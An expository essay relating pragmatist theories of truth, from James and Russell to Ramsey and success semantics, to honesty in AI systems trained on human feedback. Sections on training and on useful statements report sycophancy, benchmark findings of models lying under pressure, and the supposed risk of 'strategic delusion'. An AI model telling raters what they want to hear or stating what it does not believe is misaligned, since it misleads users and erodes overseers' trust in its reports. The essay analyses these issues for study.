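# Instrumentalist conceptions of truth and the goal of honest AI

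## The question and the terms it uses

An instrumentalist conception of truth is any view on which a belief is true because it succeeds in serving somebody's goals, or on which being true simply consists in that success. The American philosopher William James gave the best-known version in 1907. Its traditional rival is the correspondence view, on which a belief is true when the world is the way the belief represents it as being. Companies that train AI systems run into the same disagreement from another side. They want systems that answer honestly, and they train them by rewarding answers that succeed by some measure. If success is all there is to truth, it becomes hard to say how an honest system would differ from one that has learned to please. In steps, the argument runs:

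1. A belief is true if it succeeds relative to the goals of whoever holds it.
2. An honest system says what it holds true.
3. In training, success is whatever the reward measures, the reward being the number that training pushes a system to increase.
4. So training for honesty rewards a system for saying whatever earns reward, which in practice means whatever people approve of or find useful.

This argument is a reconstruction that joins a thesis about truth (step 1) to a description of engineering practice (step 3). James, who died in 1910, never made it, and an engineer can reward popular answers without believing that popularity makes them true.

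Step 1 matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose the people rating a system's answers reward a false one because they like it. On the correspondence view, the training has gone wrong, and someone could in principle find the error by comparing the answer with the world. There is no error to find on an instrumentalist conception that counts the raters' liking as success. Rejecting step 1 does not make the system honest, though, because the raters still rewarded a false answer.

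### Truth, success and rationality

Instrumentalist views differ in their success criterion, the standard for deciding whether a belief has worked. James appealed to satisfaction in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), his contemporary Charles Sanders Peirce set a much stricter criterion, defining a true belief as one that would survive inquiry however far people pushed it. A comforting falsehood could easily meet James's criterion for a while, but it is much harder to see how it could meet Peirce's.

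The encyclopedia adds that few philosophers today would equate truth with utility, and it notes the obvious difficulty that some falsehoods are useful and some truths are useless. Only the useful falsehoods threaten step 1, the claim that success is enough for truth. Useless truths, such as the exact number of pebbles on a beach last Tuesday, are not counterexamples, because step 1 does not require every truth to succeed at something.

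The same contrast between fact and advantage appears in the theory of rationality. Epistemic rationality is believing what one's evidence supports. Practical rationality, also known as instrumental rationality, is choosing effective means to one's goals. For example, a runner has lost every race this season but runs faster when she expects to win. Her evidence suggests that she will lose, but her goal gives her a motive to expect a win. If a belief were true because it served her goal, this conflict would be very hard to describe, since her belief that she will win would be true despite the evidence against it.

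Epistemic rationality does not guarantee truth either. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this point about large language models (LLMs) in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text. Because developers choose that text, they could give a model misleading evidence that led it to reasonable but false conclusions.

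### Truthfulness and honesty

The word "honest" in step 2 has a fairly exact sense in work on AI, which goes back to *Truthful AI* (2021) by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. A truthful system says what is true. An honest system says what it believes to be true. With $S$ standing for any statement, their definitions are:

$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

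$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

They add a third property. A system is "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. An honest and undeluded system is automatically truthful, because whatever it states it believes, and whatever it believes is true. Honesty alone gives no such guarantee. (A system that has no beliefs and never says anything satisfies all three definitions, so developers also have to want it to be informative.)

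*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a football example to show that an honest statement can be untrue. A referee rules on offside from the reports of linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. On one occasion they are wrong, and he repeats their call. His ruling is honest but untrue, and nobody in his position could have done better. A second referee has linesmen who never err, but he has convinced himself that somebody bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside. His ruling is also honest but untrue, this time because of his own paranoia.

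A small change to the story, which Friedl and colleagues do not make, gives the opposite case. The suspicious referee still thinks the goal was offside, but he allows it, as the linesmen advise, because he is afraid of the crowd. What he says is true, but he is being dishonest because he believes the opposite.

Evans and colleagues wanted society to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness first, largely because it is easier to check. An outsider can compare a statement with the world without first working out what the system believes. This only works if "true" means something independent of the reward. Evans and colleagues adopt a minimal view, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and which fits a range of philosophical theories. If James's formula replaced this view, a truthful system would be one whose statements are useful to believe, and the definition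 would also have to specify whether they must be useful to the speaker or to the listener.

### Whether a language model has beliefs

Honesty in this sense requires that a system have beliefs to report. On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, saying that a language model has beliefs means that it internally marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that these marks help determine its output. Sceptics deny that models have such beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, for instance, has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences of words.

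Herrmann and Levinstein think this objection confuses what training optimises with how the trained system manages to do well. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans still track the truth in some domains, as a by-product. A model trained on prediction might do the same. They leave open whether any model does, and propose four tests for a candidate representation:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer;
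- coherence: it respects logic and survives rephrasing;
- uniformity: it works the same way across subjects;
- use: it actually influences the output.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) have since run these tests in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained probes, which are small models that read another model's internal activations, and found strong accuracy in large models but only moderate coherence. For the test of use, they pushed the activations along the direction that a probe had found, and this reliably changed what the model did.

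Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred models' degrees of belief from behaviour alone. They put 16 differently worded requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number per case for the model's degree of belief, then used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse.

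How much this settles depends on what one thinks a belief is. Some philosophers hold that a system has certain beliefs if and only if assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs predicts its actions well enough. For them this is close to direct evidence, but it should persuade others much less. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe a camp which holds that models learn only patterns in the form of language and lack the contact with meaning that belief requires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. A claim about what a model believes may therefore need to specify the conversation it applies to.

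### How training on human feedback works

Step 3 is easiest to see in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three stages. Developers first train a language model to respond to questions instead of merely continuing a text. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the last stage, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People usually don't judge the answers at this stage, so the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model predicts they would approve of.

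The reward model has a simple mathematical core, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in its standard form. For a question $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent. A lead of two points gives about 88 per cent.

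No term in the formula stands for whether an answer is true. Truth affects the result only to the extent that the people choosing between answers recognise it and care about it. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It was better than the alternative shown, perhaps because it was clearer or less wrong, and both answers may have been false. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear". Researchers call this sycophancy when it makes answers less accurate.

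Step 3 is therefore close to a literal description of RLHF. But RLHF is now only one part of training, and in other parts the evaluator (the person, model or program whose verdict on an answer sets the reward) is a program that checks a result. The meaning of "success" in step 3 depends on the evaluator.

### Useful beliefs and useful statements

The argument also uses "success" for two different things. Step 1 concerns the success of beliefs, but the reward in step 3 goes to what a system outputs, so it measures the success of utterances. A goal can give someone reason to hold accurate beliefs without giving them reason to share those beliefs. For example, a car dealer who knows that a gearbox is about to fail benefits from his accurate belief, because he knows to keep the test drive short and to sell this week. He also benefits from saying that the gearbox is sound, but only because the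 statement is false and the buyer accepts it. The dealer's success gives even a committed instrumentalist no reason to call the statement true, since the dealer doesn't believe it.

Some evidence suggests that language models show the same split. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else, for example by having them write a press statement for a client with an awkward fact to hide. They counted a statement as a lie when it contradicted the model's belief. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (a correlation of −0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the scenarios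 were built to elicit lies, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. I would put more weight on the fact that the two correlations have opposite signs.

The opposite signs matter more than the levels because they suggest that whatever makes a model's beliefs accurate does not by itself make its statements match those beliefs.

Evans and colleagues warn of "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system for stating a falsehood and also penalises it for saying what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Its statement would then be honest by definition but still false.

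Four questions therefore apply to the dealer and to every case from James onwards. What counts as success? Who or what judges it? Can a false statement pass that judgment? Which step of the argument does the case support or break? For the dealer, success is a sale, the buyer judges it, and a false statement passes until the gearbox fails. His case breaks the inference to step 4, because the statement that earns him money is the opposite of what he believes.

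## William James, Bertrand Russell and the claim that truth is what works

James set out his account of truth in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, the sixth of the lectures he published in 1907 as *Pragmatism*. Pragmatists explain a concept by the practical difference it makes, so James asked what difference it makes to someone's life if their belief is true.

James started from the dictionary definition of truth as the agreement of ideas with reality. He accepted this definition but thought nobody had properly explained what "agreement" means. The popular answer is that a true idea copies its object. This works for simple cases, such as a person who shuts their eyes and pictures the clock on the wall, who has a fair copy of its dial. But unless they are a clockmaker, their idea of the mechanism hardly copies anything, and it is difficult to see what their idea of the spring's elasticity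 could copy.

James proposed instead that an idea agrees with reality when it guides a person successfully through experience, either straight to the thing the idea is about or near enough to deal with it better than they otherwise would. He called this process verification and held that "truth happens to an idea", meaning that an idea becomes true by being verified.

### The walker and the cow-path

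James's main example is a starving man, lost in the woods, who comes across what looks like a cow-path. He thinks there must be a house at the end, follows the path, finds the house and saves himself. When he sets off, his idea of the house is only an expectation, and seeing the house completes its verification. James said we can call such an idea useful because it is true or true because it is useful. He thought both phrases meant exactly the same thing, that the idea can be verified and has been.

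Most beliefs are never checked directly. Nobody in James's audience had opened the clock on the wall to check that it was one, but they used it to time the lecture without trouble, and James counted that as good enough. He compared such beliefs to banknotes, which circulate as long as nobody refuses them. Banknotes work only because there is cash somewhere, and unchecked beliefs similarly depend on somebody having checked some beliefs directly.

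The cow-path example doesn't specify what counts as success. Suppose there is no house, but the path leads to a road, where a passing farmer picks the man up. His belief saved his life, but it was false, as he himself would admit. This false belief passes the test if success means benefit to the believer, but fails if success means reaching the thing the belief is about.

In the example, James said that the thought is useful because the house is useful, which suggests he meant arrival. But later in the same lecture he called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", and added that it could be expedient "in almost any fashion". That sounds much more like benefit. Much of the quarrel with Russell is about which of the two James meant.

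James added that a true belief must be expedient "in the long run and on the whole", because a belief can fit all experience so far and still fail later. Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the earth at the centre of the universe, served people for centuries before they gave it up as false. In James's account, later generations could say that the better view had been true all along, even before anyone had thought of it. He defined an absolutely true belief as one that no further experience could ever alter, and he treated this as an ideal that people approach without expecting to reach it.

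The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that James never said how long the long run should be. It is perhaps an hour for the walker, but it could be many centuries for a religion, and anyone who has to judge the religion today has only the record so far.

James also thought that people have very little freedom in what they can successfully believe. Their beliefs have to fit what they see and touch, the rules of logic and arithmetic, and everything they have already established. He called it an "impudent slander" to say that pragmatists let anyone call a pleasant statement true.

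Near the end of the lecture, James argued that people have a duty to acknowledge a truth only when it is expedient to do so. If someone asks him the time and he replies with his home address, his answer is true, but he had no reason to give it. He added that when a truth and a falsehood both bear on the situation, one must always prefer the truth. James therefore used expediency to limit which truths people must bring up, and did not treat it as a reason to say false things.

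### Russell's objections

Bertrand Russell criticised James in two articles, published in January 1908 and April 1909, and reprinted both in *Philosophical Essays* (1910). The later article also discusses F. C. S. Schiller, James's main ally in Britain, at length.

The best-known objection to James's theory is that some falsehoods are useful and some truths are useless. James replied that people keep useless truths in memory and in reference books in case they ever need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the objection partly to Russell, but he gave little weight to everyday useful falsehoods. He even granted that there seem to be few, if any, beliefs that are false yet clearly useful.

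Russell's own example is a person who is alone in the universe. The belief that other people exist would still work perfectly, because everything would look as if it were true and the person would be happier for holding it. By the pragmatist's definition the belief would then be true, even though nobody else existed. Russell remarked that this kind of truth would do nothing for the person's loneliness. Someone who is worried about being alone wants other people to exist, and would not be comforted to learn that believing in them is useful.

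The appeal to the long run does not help here, because no later experience would expose the mistake. A determined pragmatist could answer that if no possible experience would reveal a difference, there is no real difference. This answer is reasonable for rival descriptions of the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time thought carried light, but it is much harder to accept when the beliefs are about one's friends.

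Russell's central objection was that calling a belief true expresses a different thought from saying that it furthers one's purposes. He argued that the word "means" has two senses. A dark cloud means rain because one can infer rain from it, while the French word *pluie* means rain because that is what a speaker has in mind when using it. In his view, the pragmatists had at best found a connection of the first kind, since people tend to go on calling a belief true when it serves them. It does not follow that, when they call it true, they are saying that it serves them.

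Russell argued that "this belief is true" and "this belief is useful" express different thoughts. If someone persuades you that a belief is useful and you then conclude that it is true, you have made an inference. There would be no inference to make if the two phrases meant the same thing.

This counts against any pragmatist who claims to report what ordinary speakers mean by "true". It is less decisive against a claim about what truth consists in. Someone who knows that a glass contains water may still have to discover that it contains H₂O, even though water is H₂O. James could have said that truth consists in usefulness in the same way that water consists of H₂O. That would answer the argument from meaning, though the case of the last person in the universe would still be a problem for him.

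Russell also complained that usefulness is often harder to establish than truth. He said it is easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking them infallible have been good on the whole. Many French revolutionaries believed Rousseau's theory that political authority comes from a social contract. It is far simpler to find out that nobody ever signed such a contract than to judge the belief by its effects. Judging the effects would require disentangling the belief's influence on a century of European history and then deciding whether that influence was good, which people would do according to their politics.

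The strength of this objection depends on the case. When the walker sees the house, he learns at the same moment that his belief was true and that it was useful. But pragmatists present their method as especially suited to religious and philosophical disputes, where the benefits of a belief are hardest to add up.

Then there is the further judgement that anyone has to make in order to use the definition. Russell summarised pragmatism as the view that a truth is anything it pays to believe. To find out whether a statement $p$ is true, one therefore has to know whether it pays to believe $p$. Write $U(p)$ for the claim that it does. $U(p)$ is itself a claim that could be true or false, and if the definition applies to it as well, a series begins:

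$$p \text{ is true} \iff U(p)$$

$$U(p) \text{ is true} \iff U(U(p))$$

and so on without end. Russell did not write the series out. He argued that a pragmatist has to stop at the start, by treating the benefits of a belief as a plain fact that anybody can observe and to which the definition does not apply. He then pointed out that these benefits are nothing like as easy to observe as that requires.

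An endless series is a serious fault in a test of truth, because nobody could ever finish applying the test. It need not be a fault in a definition. Defining truth as correspondence with the facts also produces an endless series, since the claim that $p$ corresponds with the facts must itself correspond with the facts. If the pragmatist stops the series, he must accept at least one kind of fact, about what a belief did for someone, that holds whether or not believing it is useful. People who judge AI systems also make claims about facts of this kind. A man who rates a chatbot's advice about his rash as helpful is claiming that the advice helped, and he is wrong if the rash was already clearing up.

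Perhaps Russell's most telling point is that pragmatists used the word "works" more broadly than scientists do. When astronomers say that the law of gravitation works, they mean that the planets' calculated positions match the observed ones, not that believing the law is comforting or makes people behave better. Pragmatists presented their theory as a generalisation from scientific practice, but they counted every good effect of a belief in its favour, including the emotional ones. Russell thought that the success of science didn't support this wider sense of the word. His distinction separates the two readings of the cow-path story, in which the belief works either because it correctly predicts a house or because it leads to the man's rescue. It also separates an AI system's answer that passes a check against the facts from one that pleases its reader.

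### A definition of truth and a test for it

Russell used a library to explain the difference between a definition and a test. People look in the catalogue to find out whether a library has a certain book. But "the book is in the library" means that the book is on a shelf somewhere, not that the catalogue lists it, even if the catalogue contains no mistakes. One property is a test for another (Russell's word was "criterion") when the same things have both, and the test is useful when it is easier to detect than the other property. Russell imagined a scholar of libraries who has lost all taste for reading and proposes to save the taxpayer money by keeping the catalogue and destroying the books.

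Russell thought there would be much less to say against the claim that usefulness is only a test of truth, and some of his objections are weaker against it. "True" and "useful" can then differ in meaning, just as a catalogue entry differs from the book it lists. An occasional useful falsehood is also tolerable, because people rely on imperfect tests all the time.

The objection that usefulness is hard to establish becomes more serious, since a test is meant to be easier than what it replaces. Russell raised a further difficulty by asking how anybody could know that the test was a good one. They would have to check many beliefs to see whether the useful ones were also true, and for this they would need some other way of telling which were true. Likewise, developers who want to treat people's approval as a sign that an AI system's answers are true need a set of questions whose answers they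 know by other means.

Some philosophers reject this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Susan Haack, a philosopher of logic, who argued in 1976 that the classical pragmatists could not have accepted it because they held that the meaning of a concept lies in its use. On that view, an account of how people recognise truths would already cover most of what there is to say about truth. This explains why James did not retreat to the weaker claim, but it does not answer Russell's question about how to check the test.

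### James's replies

In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), James explicitly declined to retreat to the view that good consequences are merely a sign by which people recognise truths. He wrote that they are the motive behind calling any belief true, whether or not the believer is aware of it. A person doesn't have to add up the benefits of a belief before accepting it, so the difficulty of adding them up is no objection. This reply works, but if people don't consult the consequences when they decide what to believe, the theory doesn't help them decide.

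James had a better answer to the argument about meaning. The belief that other people exist is about other people. A pragmatist who says that this belief works is describing the believer from outside. James compared this to calling a speech eloquent, which describes the speech's effect on its audience and doesn't imply that the speech is about eloquence. So he could say that the truth of a belief consists in its working without saying that believers are thinking about whether it works.

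Russell also charged that, on the pragmatist definition, it could be true that something exists when it does not. James gave two replies, which are hard to reconcile. In one, he said that "true" always means true for a particular believer. A pragmatist critic who thought that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays could grant that James's belief in Shakespeare's authorship was true for James, given how it worked for him, and still deny that Shakespeare wrote a word of them. This more or less concedes the charge. In the other reply, James insisted that if he has truly said that something exists, then it must exist. Somebody must be able to find the object, or sure signs of it, and nothing else James knows may contradict his opinion.

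James went further in the preface, where he wrote that in countless cases an idea works only because its object exists. The walker's belief works because there is a house. James still wanted to use "truth" to mean the idea's success and not the fact that explains it, and he thought much of the dispute was over this choice of words. But on this account, nobody can make a belief work in the relevant sense just by liking it.

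In the same preface, James also partly withdrew the claim that had caused most of the trouble. In *Pragmatism*, he had discussed the Absolute, a single all-embracing mind that some philosophers of the period believed in. He didn't share the belief, but he said it was true to the extent that it gave people "moral holidays", a rest from worrying about the state of the universe. Two years later he regretted his "unguarded language" and withdrew the concession, with some sarcasm about his critics.

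James challenged people who define truth as correspondence, among them the American philosopher James Bissett Pratt, who had said that an idea is true when its object is as one thinks it. James imagined uttering a made-up word, "skrkl", and claiming that it was true. Nothing settles whether he is right, because nothing connects the word with one object in the universe more than with any other. He argued that an idea needs some route to its object before it can be about that object, and that its truth depends on what one would find by following the route. It is fair to ask anyone who treats "correspondence" as self-explanatory to explain that route. The argument supports the reading on which success is arrival at the object, but not the one on which success is benefit.

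James's defenders say that Russell never engaged with this better version. The philosopher John Kaag, in *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth*, calls Russell's target a caricature. He says James never reduced truth to convenience or momentary usefulness. By "experience", Kaag says, James meant something that people share, extend over time and test against a world that resists them.

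That is right about momentary usefulness, but Russell did not hide the qualification. He quoted James's words about the long run, though not the explanation that follows them. Kaag also says that James immediately distinguished the expedient from the merely agreeable. James does exclude fleeting benefits in the lecture, but in the same passage he allows a belief to be expedient "in almost any fashion", which hardly excludes agreeable ones. Elsewhere in *Pragmatism*, in a passage that Russell quotes, James said that an idea is true so long as believing it is profitable to our lives. Russell took sentences like these literally and missed the more careful view that James also held.

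### How far success can drift from fact

Other pragmatists chose different criteria for success, and some of these tie truth much more closely to the facts than others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main versions.

Of the pragmatist accounts of truth, Peirce's is the closest to the ordinary one. He held that a true belief is one that would survive unlimited inquiry, and he explicitly denied that any actual satisfaction could amount to truth. A belief does not become true because people cling to it, however long they do so. No vote, rating or experiment can therefore settle whether a belief is true, because each is a finite part of an inquiry that could always continue.

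A drawback of Peirce's definition is that nobody can ever say that inquiry is over. Cheryl Misak, a present-day philosopher who works in Peirce's tradition, accepts that on such a view we are never in a position to judge whether a belief is true. Another problem is what Peirce called buried secrets, facts that no investigation could now recover. The number of pebbles on a beach last Tuesday is probably one of them. Peirce's definition makes it awkward to say that there was a definite number, though it is natural to think there was.

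John Dewey, the third of the classical American pragmatists, came to think that the word "truth" had too many unwanted associations, and mostly replaced it with "warranted assertibility". In his view, an assertion is warranted when it results from a properly conducted inquiry, and before the inquiry it is neither true nor false. A good conclusion solves the problem that the inquiry addressed. Dewey counted cooking and repairing small engines as forms of inquiry.

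The comparison with a lock is apt, because whether a lock opens does not depend on what anyone wants. But Dewey tied truth to inquiries that people have actually completed, and a careful inquiry can still end in a mistake. The football referee in the earlier discussion of honesty had reliable linesmen, and so had excellent grounds for the one call he got wrong. Peirce could say that further inquiry would have exposed the error, but it is less clear what Dewey could say if nobody ever reopened the question.

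Schiller moved towards linking truth with social approval. Russell quotes a footnote in which Schiller observed that what works tends to win social recognition, but also that what wins social recognition largely works for that reason. If everyone around you holds a belief, holding it too will often make your life easier. Russell concluded that, on Schiller's theory, persecution could make a false doctrine true, since a persecutor can make it very useful to agree with him.

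Richard Rorty, who revived pragmatism in the 1970s, came closest to identifying truth with approval. In 1979 he wrote that truth is "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying" (*ceteris paribus* means "other things being equal"). Taken at face value, the phrase equates truth with what a community accepts. Rorty later admitted that it was provocative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes clear that it was not his whole view. He came to say that truth is indefinable, and he recognised a cautionary use of the word, as when someone says that a claim is justified but might not be true. That remark would make no sense if truth were only what one's peers accept.

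Misak and the Australian philosopher Huw Price reacted against this. They describe what the concept of truth does in conversation instead of defining it, and argue that conversation would break down without it. Price distinguishes three standards to which people hold a speaker: she should believe what she says, she should have enough evidence for it, and it should be true. If people applied only the first two, two sincere speakers with decent evidence could contradict each other, and neither would have any reason to think that something had gone wrong. The standard of truth supplies the friction that makes them treat the disagreement as a problem. For Misak, someone who asserts a claim also takes on obligations, such as giving reasons for it and considering how others could check it.

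Price's standard of belief is what Evans and colleagues call honesty, and his standard of truth is what they call truthfulness. Neither Price nor Misak says that truth consists in some kind of success, so on their views a developer cannot substitute a reward for truth.

The other versions allow that substitution, with differing results. An honest speaker says only what she believes, and to believe something is to take it to be true. If Rorty's phrase replaces "true", an honest speaker says only what she expects her peers to let pass. If those peers are the people who rate an AI system's answers, an honest system says what it expects them to approve of, which is also the conclusion of the argument about training.

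James's account gives nearly the same result if one leaves out the long run, because raters can say immediately whether an answer suits them. If one includes it, their approval is at most evidence, which later experience can overturn. Dewey would ask how the raters reached their verdict, and a quick choice between two answers would hardly count as a controlled inquiry. On Peirce's account, an honest system would say what it expects to survive all further investigation. Approval cannot replace that standard, because the investigation would also examine whether the people who approved were right.

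James's reply to Russell gives a reason to resist the exchange even in Rorty's case. A belief is about its object, whatever its truth consists in. Suppose a system believes a medicine is dangerous but calls it safe because its raters like to hear that. If Rorty's phrase were correct, the raters' approval might make the statement true, but the system would still have been dishonest, because it said something about the medicine that it did not believe.

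## Frank Ramsey and the claim that truth is what makes actions succeed

At 24, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a way to connect truth with success without making useful falsehoods true. The sketch takes up a few sentences of *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), to which the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote a reply.

Ramsey's example is a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. He thought one could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them. The chicken has no words, but on Ramsey's account its belief is about poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. More generally, he suggested that any actions that are useful if and only if $p$ might count as a belief that $p$. Such a belief is true if $p$, or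 equivalently, if the actions are useful.

If the caterpillars are harmless, the chicken has missed a meal needlessly and its belief is false. Suppose avoiding caterpillars also keeps the chicken calm. James's broad sense of "expedient" would seem to count the calm in the belief's favour. On Ramsey's account the calm is irrelevant, because the chicken would be just as calm if the caterpillars were harmless. In a footnote, Ramsey remarked that "it is useful to believe $p$", in his sense, is equivalent to $p$. So he could accept James's equation of the true with the useful for beliefs of this kind, but only because he had excluded every benefit that doesn't depend on $p$.

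Ramsey was explaining what a belief is about, and he thought that this explanation left no separate problem of truth. In the chicken's case, success determines which condition the belief is about, but whether that condition holds depends on the caterpillars. In the same paper he argued that saying it is true that Caesar was murdered adds nothing to saying that Caesar was murdered. This is close to the minimal view of truth that Evans and colleagues adopt for AI systems.

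Ramsey was modest about the idea. He applied it only to beliefs like the chicken's, then discussed beliefs that people express in words. At the end of the paper he called his pragmatism "very vague and undeveloped" and said, surprisingly, that it came from Russell.

### One belief and many desires

J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in "Success Semantics" (1990), which gave the theory its name. A belief's truth condition is how the world has to be for the belief to be true. According to Whyte, it is whatever guarantees that when the belief and a desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire. Nanay (2012) quotes Whyte's formula in *Success semantics*.

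The phrase "any desire" is essential. Suppose Maya believes that the London train leaves at five. She reaches the platform just before five if she wants to catch it, and just after five if she wants to avoid her former boss, who takes that train. She might also bet a colleague that it leaves at five. Catching the train requires only that it leave at five or a little later, so her success in catching it would also fit a belief that it leaves at ten past. But if it did leave at ten past, she would meet her boss on the platform and lose her bet. All three actions succeed only if the train leaves at five.

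An action based on a false belief can succeed by luck. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, describes someone who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. The two mistakes would cancel out every time he relied on his own watch, but not if he told his brother, whose watch is right, to meet him on the train. González de Prado Salas reports that Whyte accepted that a false belief can lead to a successful action, but held that only a true one could make all the actions that might follow from it succeed.

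Success here means that what the person wants happens, not that they feel satisfied. In Whyte's example, a woman wants real cherries but cannot tell them from imitations. She eats the imitations, enjoys them and goes back to the same seller, but she has not got what she wanted. Success is hard to distinguish from satisfaction without already knowing what she wants, yet Whyte's theory must explain desires as well as beliefs. He proposed that the object of a basic desire is whatever would end the desire and reinforce the behaviour that led to it, however much the person's senses improved. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we cannot say which improvements are relevant without already knowing that the woman wants cherries.

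### Why the success of true beliefs is robust

In *Invariances* (2001), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people care about truth because true beliefs are useful for so many purposes. He compared truth to what John Rawls called a primary good, something, such as money, that people have reason to want whatever else they want. False beliefs sometimes succeed too, but Nozick said that "their success is not robust", since a false belief that serves one goal is a poor basis for pursuing others in different circumstances. Computer scientists have since tried to prove related claims about capable agents.

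Some falsehoods are robust over a very wide range of situations. Nozick pointed out that Newton's physics, though strictly false, predicts successfully because in many domains its predictions match or come close to those of relativity. An engineer could build bridges for a lifetime without finding the mistake. So robustness is a matter of degree, and a belief that has succeeded in every situation so far may still fail in the next.

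Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, applies Nozick's idea to language models. These models learn to predict text, so they assign high probability to a falsehood if their training text repeats it often enough. If Berlin appeared repeatedly in that text as the capital of France, a perfectly trained model would repeat the error. Lopez-Paz proposes judging a statement by whether it holds up across independent sources and changes of circumstance.

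He illustrates the difference with a small statistical example, taken from earlier work on machine learning. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, rather as rainfall causes floods and floods cause people to buy sandbags. The amount of random variation in $X_1$ and $Y$ differs from one environment to another, according to a number $e$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,e^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,e^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

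Here $N(0,e^2)$ is a random number with average 0 and variance $e^2$. The best multiplier for predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ is 1 in every environment. The best multiplier for predicting $Y$ from its effect $X_2$ is $e^2/(e^2+\tfrac{1}{2})$, which is about 0.33 when $e$ is 0.5 and about 0.95 when $e$ is 3. A rule based on the effect can therefore work well in one environment and badly in another. But a system that only minimises its errors on the training data will use both quantities, because the effect improves its predictions there.

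The practical evidence is weaker than the example suggests. Lopez-Paz acknowledges only limited evidence that training systems to look for such stable relationships worked better than ordinary training. Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent, since ten newspapers that copy the same agency report will all repeat any mistake in it. I would treat robustness as what Russell called a criterion, a test for truth that can go wrong. Nozick went further and held that this invariance is what makes a fact objective.

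### Obstacles nobody thought of

Whyte's formula says that a true belief guarantees success, and it plainly doesn't. Maya can be right about the train and still miss it because she is wrong about which station it leaves from. The usual reply is to compare several actions. Write $S(A)$ for everything that must be so for an action $A$ to succeed, $b$ for the condition that the belief is about, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for whatever else each action needs:

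$$S(A_1) = b \wedge c_1, \qquad S(A_2) = b \wedge c_2, \qquad S(A_3) = b \wedge c_3$$

The sign $\wedge$ means "and". If the extra conditions have nothing in common, $b$ is the part that all three share. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations.

Robert Brandom raised a harder problem in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994). Even if all of Maya's beliefs are true, she could miss the train because someone has locked the station gate and she has no belief about the gate. For her true beliefs to guarantee success, she would need one about the gate, another about fallen trees on the road, and so on without end.

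Whyte replied that anyone who acts also has a single general belief that nothing will get in the way. If Maya fails, at least this belief was false. Nanay argues that the reply fails on either reading of the general belief. If people are supposed to need this belief in order to act, they often act without it, because they attempt things they are unsure of. If it is defined as whatever else has to be true for the action to succeed, then true beliefs guarantee success only because the general belief was defined that way.

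González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of emptiness is too quick, because one can still learn something by comparing actions, but he objects that the comparison never ends. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might cook pasta in it or use it to calibrate a thermometer. Rotten pasta ruins only the cooking, and enough salt in the water ruins only the calibration, so neither freshness nor the absence of salt is part of what the belief is about. But very low air pressure lowers the boiling point and ruins both, so comparing these two actions can't rule out that the belief is partly about air pressure. A third action might settle that, but there could always be another obstacle common to all three. The problem is worse for animals that can do fewer things with a belief, which is a difficulty for a theory that Ramsey introduced with the example of a chicken.

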